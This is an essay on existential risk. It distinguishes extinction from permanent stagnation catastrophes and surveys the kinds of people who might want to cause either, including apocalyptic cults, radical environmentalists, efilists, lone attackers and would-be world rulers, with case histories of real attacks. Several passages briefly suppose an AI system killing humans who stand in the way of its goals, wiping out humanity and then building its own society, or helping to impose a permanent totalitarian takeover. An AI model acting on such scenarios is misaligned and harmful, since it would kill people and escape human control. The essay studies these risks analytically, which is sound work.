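# Who could cause human extinction or permanent stagnation, and how widely available AI changes what they can do

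## What separates an extinction catastrophe from a stagnation catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently and severely reduces what it can become. Some possible causes are natural, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. Others are human-made, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a badly designed artificial intelligence. People have worried about humanity destroying itself since at least the first atomic bombs, but the academic field that studies all these dangers together took shape only in the early 2000s. Most of its work has dealt with hazards and technologies. A smaller literature is about who might cause a catastrophe with these technologies, on purpose or by mistake, and how many of them could get the means to do so.

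An *extinction catastrophe* leaves no human alive, while a *stagnation catastrophe* leaves survivors in a severely reduced condition from which they never recover. The two catastrophes differ in how much destruction they require and in who could want them.

### One definition, split in two

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable risk. Genocide is local but terminal, which for Bostrom means that the targets either die or suffer irreversible damage that radically reduces their chance of living as they aspire to. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He defines them as risks whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

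In *Agential Risks* (2016), Émile Torres splits that definition at the "or", calling the first half "extinction risk" and the second "stagnation risk". People would survive a stagnation catastrophe, but in a lasting state of deprivation that Torres compares to life in present-day North Korea or in the Paleolithic.

Torres also changed the wording, from Bostrom's lost potential to a permanent and severe reduction in quality of life. A prosperous society that stopped inventing forever would lose most of its potential in Bostrom's sense, even if its members lived as well as anyone alive today. Torres seems to have noticed this difference. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as philosophytorres, Torres suggested "population risks" and "quality risks" as possible replacement names, then doubted that "quality" and "stagnation" cover exactly the same outcomes. The definition of stagnation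 catastrophe given above requires a severely reduced condition, so it excludes the prosperous but static society.

A simpler definition of existential catastrophe, covering only extinction, would miss cases that worry researchers about as much: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilization never returns, a permanent totalitarian world regime, or a change of climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that such a definition would also need repairs. It could count only premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. And it is not obviously a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolves into some other intelligent and sentient species.

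### Which outcomes count as stagnation

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the two-way division with four classes of existential risk, based on "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization may collapse for good, progress may level off, or collapse and recovery may alternate for a very long time.
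- *Flawed realization*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have created, and nobody can put this right.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity in good order and loses its prospects later. Bostrom sees little practical reason to plan for this, since people now can affect it only by avoiding the other three.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* (2020) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In the book, he divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization stays intact but is "locked into a terrible form".

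Stagnation catastrophe covers both of Ord's classes in which humanity survives. It matches Bostrom's four classes less closely, because Bostrom sorts outcomes mainly by the technology humanity reaches, while a stagnation catastrophe depends on the condition of the survivors. A few cases show where the schemes differ.

| Outcome | Bostrom's class (2013) | Ord's class | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
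| All humans die and no intelligent successor remains | Human extinction | Extinction | Extinction catastrophe |
| Civilization collapses and the survivors never rebuild it | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse | Stagnation catastrophe |
| A world tyranny blocks new technology for good | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia | Stagnation catastrophe |
| A world tyranny with mature technology keeps people in misery for good | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia | Stagnation catastrophe |
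| Machines without consciousness replace all people | Flawed realization | Extinction | Extinction catastrophe |
| People live comfortably but technology never advances much further | Permanent stagnation | Unclear | Neither |
| 99 per cent of people die and the survivors rebuild | None | None | Neither |

The row about machines depends on how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, so by his definition humanity would survive in a world run by intelligent machines. Ord takes a similar view. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as extending the word to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Under such definitions, an AI system that killed everyone and then built a flourishing society might not have caused an existential catastrophe. Whether any human is left alive is a simpler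 test, because it doesn't require deciding what the machines' lives are worth.

Economists use "stagnation" to mean something milder, such as a decade of weak growth or a long period with little invention. These are not stagnation catastrophes, and some much worse events aren't either. Bostrom's 2002 examples of endurable global risks include major worldwide recessions, a worldwide "dark age" that eventually passes, and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. He calls the last extremely horrible but still counts it as endurable, because humanity could recover.

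Stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and people living through it can at most judge its permanence probable. Greaves gives the example of an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the world that looks highly likely to last forever. Someone writing shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain, since the regime might still fall.

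Perhaps for that reason, stagnation has had less attention than extinction. In 2002 Bostrom used the term "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but its further development is permanently thwarted. He thought this much less probable than a "bang", a relatively sudden extinction by accident or deliberate act, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. By 2013 he was pointing out that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction, and that the other classes were comparably serious.

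### Whose idea of progress?

The idea of stagnation implies that humanity should have been progressing toward something, and the founding texts are fairly specific about what. Torres's 2016 paper explains the loss "from a transhumanist perspective", transhumanism being the view that people should use technology to move past their natural limits. On this account, extinction and stagnation both prevent a "posthuman" state in which at least one core human capacity exceeds those limits, and an agent who aims at stagnation is one whose ideology is incompatible with reaching that state. Bostrom defined crunches in the same terms in 2002, and in 2013 he added that permanently preventing any such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

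Many people do not share this ideal. If the whole world peacefully and permanently decided to leave human biology as it is, that could be a catastrophe by the transhumanist standard, and anyone who argued for it would be a danger to humanity. This seems a bad result for a concept that governments might use to decide whom to watch.

The field's history helps explain the suspicion. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace its beginnings to a group of transhumanists who feared that uncontrolled advances in AI threatened both human survival and their own vision of a technological utopia. One chapter of the anthology, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, calls the original paradigm the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and criticizes it as elitist and limited in its methods. Torres has since joined the critics and published an attack on the "radical utopianism" behind the most prominent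 notion of existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, makes a different complaint. It argues that genocide already fits Bostrom's phrase about a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, because those who commit it try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. Bostrom's 2002 scheme does include genocide, as a local terminal risk, but the complaint shows how much the phrase's meaning depends on who decides what humanity's potential is.

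The usual reply is that people can object to irreversible deprivation without being transhumanists. Bostrom's test case in 2013 is a small population that "ekes out a miserable existence within a wrecked ecosystem" while great technological capabilities go unused. He expects general agreement that this would be a catastrophe if it were irreversible, and he offers several grounds that do not depend on adding up future happiness. One is the philosopher Robert Adams's view that people owe some loyalty to the shared project of the human future. Another is that people may have a duty to hand on what their ancestors left them. A third is that if nobody is yet sure what is most worth having, there is value in keeping the ability to find out and change course. This last argument is neutral between a posthuman future and a simple rural one, since a society that has chosen to live without machines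 can reconsider if it still has the means.

Greaves partly turns this objection around by pointing out that people also dispute whether extinction is bad. Some hold views in population ethics that make it hard to say what is wrong with people never coming into existence. Others give so much weight to suffering that, on their view, an end to human life might not be bad, or believe that humans do more harm than good to other animals. Greaves suggests that people with such views would probably still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. So there may be wider agreement that the worst kinds of stagnation are existential catastrophes than that extinction is one.

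The reply works for misery and tyranny but not for the comfortable plateau, which is the main reason for leaving that case out. Some cases in between are still disputed. For example, Torres makes a comparison with Paleolithic life, but a few radical environmentalists would regard a return to it as a success.

### A lower threshold, and some arithmetic

An event can be far worse than anything in recorded history without causing extinction or permanent stagnation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some future invention might devastate civilization by default. He defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts more than a decade. He chose a threshold lower than existential catastrophe because he was considering drastic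 remedies, including much more surveillance and stronger world government, and harm well short of extinction could be enough to justify them. Bostrom calls the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it the *apocalyptic residual*.

With a world population of 8 billion, the first arm of the threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. An attack or a war that killed 99 per cent of everyone would cause 7.92 billion deaths, more than six times the threshold, and leave 80 million people alive, roughly the present population of Germany. This would not be extinction, and it would be stagnation only if the survivors and their descendants never recovered.

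Even killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave 800,000 survivors, and killing 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,000. The share killed would have to reach about 99.99999999 per cent before the expected number of survivors fell below one. An attacker would not need to kill quite that many people directly, since a handful of scattered survivors might die out on their own. Still, killing Bostrom's 15 per cent is very far from ending the species, so evidence that someone could do it is not evidence that they could cause extinction.

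In a passage that Bostrom quotes in 2013, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. His argument relies on the surviving 1 per cent carrying human history forward. If they never recovered, much of the difference between the two wars would disappear. This is the argument for treating stagnation as a catastrophe of the same order as extinction.

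### A tool needs an agent

Thresholds measure damage but don't specify who causes it. Torres defines an agent as anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology that serves an agent's purposes. A missile launch requires someone to launch the missile, and an engineered pandemic requires someone to engineer the pathogen. *Agential risk* is the risk from an agent combined with a sufficiently destructive tool.

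Torres (2016) uses a thought experiment in *Who would destroy the world?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to argue for studying both weapons and the people who might use them. World A has many kinds of weapon powerful enough to destroy it, and almost every citizen has access to them. World B has one such weapon, which only a quarter of the population can access. Judged by the weapons alone, B is safer, but most people will change their minds when they learn that peaceniks live in A and psychopaths live in B.

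The example shows that counting weapons is not enough to tell how dangerous a world is. It does not show that character matters more than access, because everyone in each world is the same extreme type. Real populations are mixed, so wider access raises the chance that someone dangerous has it.

AI is first of all a tool, and two terms help describe its effect. *Uplift* is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the other resources they already have. An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. AI systems may also be agents. Torres's 2016 paper treats an AI system as an agent once it reaches human-level intelligence, although the paper's general definition of an agent, something that can choose its own actions, seems less demanding.

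To isolate motive from means, Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every person on Earth had one. The paper argues that a human agent needs two unusual properties to cause extinction. The agent must put no value on surviving the event, and must be *omnicidal*, wanting every other human being dead as well. Most states and political terrorists have neither property, since they want to change the world and go on living in it. Causing permanent stagnation doesn't require either one, because someone could set out to cripple civilization permanently without wishing to die or to kill anybody.

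So the button test gives different results for the two catastrophes, and the list of people who might press the button should be longer for stagnation. The test separates the two less clearly than Torres's definitions suggest. A superintelligent machine could kill every human and survive, so it need not be suicidal to cause extinction. A person who wanted everyone else dead but hoped to survive would be aiming at stagnation under Torres's scheme, but in practice a lone survivor would only postpone extinction by one lifetime.

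### Terror and error

The button test covers only people who press on purpose. Torres calls a deliberate catastrophe *agential terror* and an unintended one *agential error*. The first term is broader than terrorism, since it would also apply to a government or a machine that acted deliberately. The two differ only in intention, so a laboratory accident and a planned attack could release the same pathogen and kill the same number of people. Torres thinks that many more agents could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would ever choose to cause one, so a world of peaceable people with dangerous tools, like World A, is still at risk.

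An attacker can also cause a different catastrophe from the one they intended, or cause one without intending any. Torres describes a state that wants regional or global power and has to guess how many nuclear missiles would force other governments to submit without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone. If it launches too many, it commits an existential error, causing an extinction it did not intend. Conversely, an omnicidal attacker who kills 99 per cent of humanity has failed to cause extinction, and the survivors may stagnate or slowly recover.

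Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a case that is harder to classify as deliberate or accidental. Keeping large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert creates a standing risk of accidental war. A state may make its weapons or control systems risky on purpose, because a threat that leaves something to chance can frighten an opponent more than one the state fully controls. An accidental war would then result from a risk that the state created deliberately.

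## Who would want every human dead?

Hardly any of the groups that governments already fear would want every human dead. Most of them meet neither of Torres's conditions for deliberate extinction, which are that the agent is suicidal and wants to kill everyone (Torres calls the combination "true omnicide"). The Irish Republican Army fought to reclaim Northern Ireland, and it could not have done that by killing everyone who lived there. North Korea's leaders want to keep a territory and a population under their control. Al-Qaeda wants to change how humanity lives. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots meet the first condition, but they die so that their own community can survive.

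Torres adds that the argument applies to North Korea only if the regime is a rational actor. A ruler about to lose everything may have no territory left to protect, and then the argument gives little reason to expect restraint.

### Agents who expect to survive

Some agents want nearly everyone dead but expect to survive themselves. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) mentions RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of enlightened revolutionaries. The group wasn't quite omnicidal, since its plan depended on some members living. If the plan had gone as they hoped, the survivors would have rebuilt, so the result would have been neither an extinction catastrophe nor a stagnation catastrophe.

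A plan like this leaves almost no room for error. To leave a hundred survivors out of 8 billion people, the attackers would have to kill 99.99999875 per cent of humanity and then stop. They would cause an extinction if whatever protected the hundred failed, or if a hundred people proved too few to last through accidents, illness and bad harvests. But Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a group like RISE, which means to repopulate the Earth, needs a habitable planet and so has a reason to avoid weapons that would ruin it. That seems right, but the group could still choose other weapons.

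The IRA and North Korea need large numbers of other people alive, as supporters or subjects, and that need, rather than their own wish to survive, is probably what keeps them from wanting extinction. RISE needed only its own members. A group like RISE could cause extinction by killing more people than it intended, yet a watch list based on Torres's two conditions would omit it.

Torres's requirement that the agent be omnicidal also leaves out anyone who would cause extinction by ending births rather than by killing. Torres imagines a button that sterilizes everyone on Earth, and counts the result as an extinction catastrophe. Whoever pressed it could want every living person to have a long life, and could have one too. They would only need to be willing to stop everyone from having children.

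### Apocalyptic religion

Nationalists have nothing to gain from the end of the world, but some religious believers think they do, because they care most about the afterlife or about a purified world that can begin only once this one has gone. Kallenborn and Ackerman use "cathartic utopianism" to mean the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Torres, following the terrorism researchers Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, adds that people who think they are fighting the final battle don't worry about offending their supporters, a concern that ordinarily helps restrain terrorists.

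Belief in a coming end of the world is very common and almost always harmless. Torres cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish passive believers, who prepare themselves and leave the destruction to outside forces, from activists, who think they must bring about the end themselves. They consider only the activists dangerous.

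Heaven's Gate members believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that they could escape by leaving their bodies and boarding a spacecraft behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves. They didn't try to kill anyone outside the group, so the case shows that a group can want to die without wanting human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman list Heaven's Gate as an example of cathartic utopianism, though by their own distinction it looks passive, since the members expected somebody else to carry out the recycling. In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless, but nothing in Torres's account suggests a plan against the rest of humanity.

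Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, came closer to wanting the whole world destroyed, but its members expected to survive the war they hoped to start. In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that had wanted to kill everyone, including its own members.

Torres is inconsistent about the Islamic State. In the August 2016 paper, Torres places it among movements that advocated something like omnicide, because of its prophecies about a last battle in Syria. In the *Bulletin* article that December, Torres says it doesn't belong among them, because destroying the world would interfere with Muslim control of the Middle East. The December view seems better, because in the prophecy as Torres tells it, the Muslim army wins the battle and part of it goes on to take Constantinople, so the group expects to remain on Earth for at least a while.

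Torres expected apocalyptic movements to become more common, drawing on the work of Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence. Juergensmeyer found that people turn to cosmic explanations when a crisis threatens their identity, when losing that identity is unthinkable, and when ordinary means can't solve the crisis. Torres thinks climate change and the loss of species will produce more crises of this kind. They may, but the Pew figure shows that apocalyptic belief alone predicts very little violence.

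### Radical environmentalism

Torres explains this motive with a thought experiment. If one species of cockroach had roughly halved wild vertebrate populations in forty years and started a mass extinction, people would exterminate it. Humans have caused such a decline, and Torres cites a fall of 52 per cent between 1970 and 2010. Some activists hold that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature, a view known as biocentrism, and a few of them might conclude that humanity should be exterminated too.

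Biocentrism alone doesn't justify killing everyone. If a human counts for as much as any other animal, killing 8 billion humans is still a very great loss. To justify it, an activist would also have to argue that humans will never stop doing damage and that no gentler remedy exists. Torres describes the vast majority of environmentalist movements as peaceful. These include the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the biosphere would be better off without people but reject violence and coercion.

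On September 1, 2010, James Lee entered a Discovery Channel building with a gun and explosives and took hostages. He demanded programmes about reversing human civilization, and he wanted people to stop having children. After several hours of negotiation he aimed his gun at a hostage, and police snipers killed him. Humanity would have died out if everyone had obeyed Lee, but he hoped to get his way through television. The case shows that he was willing to threaten lives to be heard, but not that he wanted to kill everyone.

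Kallenborn and Ackerman collect written statements that go further than anything Lee did. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humankind an "alien species" and a "cancer" that must be removed from the planet. In 1989 a writer in the *Earth First! Journal* asked for research into a disease that would kill humans and spare every other species, though the language is so mocking that it's hard to tell how serious the request was. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, imagining a button he could press, said he would "sacrifice myself without hesitating, if it meant millions of people would die". Unlike the other two, he was describing mass death rather than extinction, since a few million people is less than a tenth of one per cent of humanity. Others in the same broad movement, such as Ted Kaczynski, wanted to destroy civilization but leave the species alive.

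### The wish to end suffering

Negative utilitarians believe that morality's ultimate aim is to minimize suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view would require a person who could destroy humanity to do it, because nobody would be left to suffer. He called this person the "benevolent world-exploder".

Killing most people but not everyone would be of little use to a negative utilitarian. An attack that killed 99 per cent of people would leave many of the survivors injured, hungry or bereaved, so a consistent negative utilitarian might well prefer to do nothing. Torres expects such a person to look for a weapon that would very probably kill everyone, and to avoid one that would mostly add to the suffering. RISE, by contrast, could have counted a world with a hundred survivors as a success, and Linkola would apparently have settled for a few million deaths. As of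 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt strong negative utilitarianism as a platform.

Meanwhile, similar views had spread online under other names. Antinatalists think that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Efilists ("efil" is "life" spelled backwards) extend this to all sentient life. Promortalists add that those already alive would be better off dying sooner.

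On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. He killed himself, injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic's building, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's June press release, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. DW's *US authorities name California health clinic blast suspect* reports four injured. The clinic's director told The Intercept (2025) that the embryos were unharmed because the clinic stores them elsewhere. The Justice Department attributes the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it summarizes as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

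Bartkus seems to have wanted humans and other life to go extinct. In a manifesto attributed to him, which The Intercept reviewed, the author writes that once efilism wins, people can begin "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". But the author wants death to come sooner by "preferably peaceful" means and expects the sterilizing to begin only after the idea has won, which sounds more like persuasion than attack. The bombing did nothing measurable toward ending the species. In a recording quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), Bartkus allegedly called IVF the epitome of pro-life ideology, so he may have chosen the clinic as a symbol.

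It is not clear that he meant to die. The Justice Department uses the phrase "suicide bombing", but OPB noted in June 2025 that investigators had not said whether he intended to. He may also have had a personal motive. The Long Beach Post reported that a woman he called his best friend, who seems to have shared his efilist views, had recently died. In a release from the Justice Department's Los Angeles prosecutors, the head of the local FBI office said agents still needed to learn who had known about the attack and why it happened.

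Prosecutors also charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with providing material support for the bombing. They allege that he shared Bartkus's views, had posted on an antinatalist forum for nearly a decade, and wrote in 2016 about recruiting others. The law presumes him innocent. If the allegations are true, the case matters beyond the damage it caused, because two people cooperated out of a shared ideology that favours extinction. That is close to what Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen two years earlier.

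This doesn't make antinatalists in general dangerous. A person can choose not to have children, and argue that others should do the same, without wanting anyone to die. According to the Justice Department's summary, Bartkus believed it was wrong to impose life on people without their consent. That belief is also an argument against what he did, because it is hard to see how, on that view, killing people without their consent could be right.

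### Personal grievance and delusion

Some people might want humanity dead for personal reasons that no movement shares. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful will decide to exterminate the species. They suggest that despair or trauma might lead someone to attempt a murder-suicide that includes all of humanity, or that someone might have delusions of being told to end the world. They also point out that mental illness is common. Since such attacks are very rare, mental illness alone is almost no help in predicting who would commit one.

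Torres calls such people "idiosyncratic actors" and suspects that this category has the most potential members. The main example is the Columbine High School massacre of 1999, in which Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher and injured 21 others. If their largest bombs had gone off, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died. They hoped to match the spectacle of the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier. Harris wrote in his diaries about wanting to kill mankind, but he and Klebold planned mass death at only one school.

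Torres attributes the attack to a wish for revenge on bullies, and suggests that destroying the world would be the ultimate way to show others "who's boss". However, a person who wants revenge or fame needs surviving witnesses, and so has a reason to stop short of extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise the possibility that a killer might imagine an audience of God, nature, aliens or some later species on Earth. That motive seems strained for most people, but a deluded person could hold it.

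Torres also describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a long zoning dispute with his town. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another, believing God had given him the task, and then shot himself. Nobody else died. Some sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone, although Torres thinks luck may have helped.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

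Since 2025, US authorities have used the label *nihilistic violent extremists* for some violent people who don't fit the usual political categories. The FBI defines them as people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large", and who want to make society collapse by spreading chaos and destruction. In a longer version quoted by KEYT, a California television station, the FBI adds that they pursue this through "the corruption and exploitation of vulnerable populations", often including minors.

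The earliest use of the term that Court Watch could find is in a Florida sentencing memo of March 12, 2025. On a Lawfare podcast about a year later, the terrorism researcher Jacob Ware instead traced the term to the case of Nikita Casap, who had murdered his parents and ultimately aimed to kill President Trump. Just Security counts Casap's case as the second use. The FBI also applies the label to 764, an online network whose members prey on vulnerable people. Court Watch reports that University of Nebraska Omaha researchers, in a preliminary review of federal cases, found more than two dozen arrests in the previous few years that would fit the definition.

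Those arrests should not be counted as arrests of omnicidal agents. The FBI defines these extremists as wanting society to collapse, which doesn't mean they want everyone dead or even want the collapse to be permanent. Bartkus fits that definition badly. An FBI official said he had "nihilistic ideations", but the reason given in the manifesto was to spare living things from suffering, which had little to do with hatred of society.

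Contributors to Just Security also think the label's definition covers too much and still misses much of the violence it is meant to describe. A critique in Lawfare concludes that the label isn't helping counterterrorism officials analyse the threat. Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports experts' warnings that blanket use of the label can hide other influences, such as white supremacy. In Casap's case, for example, calling the ideology nihilism leaves out its national socialism. Investigators found that he was affiliated with the Order of the Nine Angles, whose ideas one scholar describes as a mixture of occultism, national socialism and accelerationism (the wish to hasten society's collapse).

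The choice of label can also have legal consequences. According to an article listed in Just Security's collection *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, the Justice Department is prosecuting such cases as domestic terrorism and has charged an alleged nihilistic violent extremist with conspiracy to provide material support.

### Sorting by motive and by aim

The published lists of dangerous agents all include religious and environmental motives but differ on most of the rest. Torres's August 2016 paper has five categories and omits negative utilitarians, whom Torres added in the *Bulletin* article that December. By 2018 Torres had revised the list to six categories, dropping rogue states and adding extraterrestrials. Kallenborn and Ackerman give three ideologies that could bring a group together.

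| Motive or agent | Torres, August 2016 | Torres, 2018 | Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic belief | Religious terrorists | Apocalyptic terrorists | Cathartic utopianism |
| Defence of nature | Ecoterrorists | Radical ecoterrorists | Extreme environmentalism |
| Ending suffering | Not listed | Misguided moral actors | Strong negative utilitarianism |
| Grievance or delusion | Idiosyncratic actors | Idiosyncratic actors | Discussed for individuals, not as an ideology |
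| States | Rogue states | Not listed | Outside the paper's scope |
| AI systems | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | A possible weapon |
| Extraterrestrials | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Torres's 2016 list includes both agents who might want extinction and agents who would not. Torres includes states because a world dictatorship could cause stagnation. A superintelligence is on the list mainly because it might kill people who were in the way of some other goal. A programmer could also deliberately build a hostile one, and that programmer would be a dangerous agent too.

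Kallenborn and Ackerman leave idiosyncratic actors out of their three ideologies because they think one person would currently find it much harder to cause existential harm than several people working together. Nearly all members of a group have to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people to work for the end of the world. That is reassuring, but only as long as the work needs several people. If one person could do it alone, a shared ideology would no longer be necessary, and Torres's largest category would matter most.

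Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts agents by aim, and treats aim as largely independent of motive. Torres lists four possible goals:

- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilization
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Many agents have only one of these ultimate goals, though a person can hold more than one. Sorting people by goal separates some whom a list of motives would group together. Linkola, Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front all belong under radical environmentalism, but Linkola spoke of mass killing, Kaczynski wanted civilization gone, and the Gaia Liberation Front wants extinction. Aum Shinrikyo's hope of starting a world war fits the third goal. RISE is hard to classify because its members wanted to kill almost everyone without ending the species, and in the example above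 the first and fourth goals differed by a hundred people or fewer.

A person's aim seems to be a better guide than their motive to what they would do with a very destructive weapon. Motive still helps explain how people come to have their aims and what might change their minds.

### What people would do, and what they don't say

Much of the case that omnicidal agents exist depends on guesses about what someone would have done. Torres thinks that Lee would "probably" have pressed a button that sterilized everyone, and that Kaczynski would probably have pressed one that ended technological civilization. Torres also thinks that Harris and Klebold would plausibly have pressed the button if they had extended their hatred from their classmates to the whole world. But this conclusion depends mostly on the supposition, since anyone who hated the whole world enough to kill everyone would be a candidate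 for pressing it.

Nobody can test these guesses, and they could be wrong in either direction. The attackers chose particular victims, made demands or wanted an audience, and a doomsday button serves none of those purposes. Linkola risked nothing by making his remark about a button. On the other hand, someone who has spent months preparing to kill strangers and die has already overcome most of what stops other people, and pressing a button would be easier. Lee and Heemeyer acted on their beliefs, which is better evidence of commitment than a manifesto, but their acts were far smaller than killing everyone.

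Torres answers the objection that such cases are anecdotal by saying that the rare exceptions are the ones to worry about, because future technology might let one person destroy the world. This is a good reason to study unusual people, but it doesn't show that anyone in the examples would have destroyed the world if they could. A handful of chosen cases also can't show how common such people are.

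Researchers' lists also include only people who have expressed omnicidal wishes, so they miss people who keep such wishes to themselves. They also miss people whose moral views imply that killing everyone would be right but who have never drawn that conclusion, or never said it aloud. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness as well as suffering, could in principle reach the same conclusion as a negative utilitarian if killing everyone would allow much happier beings to take humanity's place.

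The lists therefore include some people who only talk, and may miss people who seriously plan to kill everyone, since they would have good reason to say nothing. Kallenborn and Ackerman hope that police and intelligence agencies can use motives to decide whom to watch. But if officers watched everyone who had voiced one of these views, they would spend most of their time on antinatalists, environmentalists and believers who will never hurt anyone, and could still miss someone who kept a plan secret.

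## Who would want, or impose, permanent stagnation?

More people could aim at permanent stagnation than at extinction, because they would not have to want to die or to kill everyone. Some fairly ordinary ambitions, such as staying in power, could lead to it.

Permanent stagnation could come about in two ways. Someone might destroy the technology that modern life depends on, leaving survivors who never rebuild it. Or someone might take control of the world and stop anyone from ever changing its government. People who want to destroy technology would oppose anyone trying to rule the world, because they hate the large organizations that a ruler would need.

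### Destroying technological civilization

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Torres quotes his call for a revolution "to overthrow not governments but the economic and technological basis of the present society". Kaczynski said the revolution might or might not be violent and could take decades. Torres doesn't think Kaczynski meant the bombs themselves to bring it about. In 1995, Kaczynski used the threat of more bombs to get newspapers to publish his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*.

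Torres says that deaths would not be the goal of such a revolution. But Kaczynski conceded in the manifesto that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He thought a later breakdown would be worse. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when most of the world farmed without industry. If that kind of farming could again feed only a billion people, a sudden collapse today would kill about 7 billion.

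It is less clear that Kaczynski wanted the collapse to be permanent. He thought industrial technology would take a long time to rebuild because it depends on large-scale organization. But he accepted that an industrial society might eventually develop again, and he saw no use in worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away. Torres thinks a doomsday button would have let Kaczynski start a stagnation catastrophe, but a collapse would not count as one if people rebuilt after 500 years. To guarantee that the collapse was permanent, somebody would have to keep preventing reconstruction everywhere for centuries, which would take the kind of large organization Kaczynski wanted to abolish.

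Some later anti-technology militants have had narrower goals. Individualists Tending to the Wild, formed in Mexico in 2011, injured two academics that year with a parcel bomb at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology. Its early statements attacked nanotechnology research and borrowed heavily from Kaczynski. The group soon rejected his hope of a revolution and presented later attacks as revenge on behalf of wild nature. People who have given up on bringing down civilization can still commit murder, but they are not trying to cause permanent stagnation.

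Some people are hostile to AI companies because they want to prevent human extinction. Stop AI, a group that says it is committed to non-violence, wants to halt the development of more advanced AI for this reason. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that the company connected with someone formerly associated with the group. Anyone who attacked a laboratory because they feared extinction would be a terrorist, but they would want civilization to survive. Other people object to AI because of its effect on their jobs, or because of a data centre's effect on their town. An attack on an AI company is therefore weak evidence that the attacker wants to end civilization, unless there is also evidence of what they wanted to preserve.

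### Rulers who would never give up power

Torres suggests two ways a state could impose permanent stagnation. A dictatorship like North Korea's might grow into a world government and control everyone until the Earth became unlivable. Or countries might set up a benevolent world government, perhaps out of the United Nations or the European Union, and a demagogue might later take it over. In both cases, a ruler who wanted to survive could still impose stagnation.

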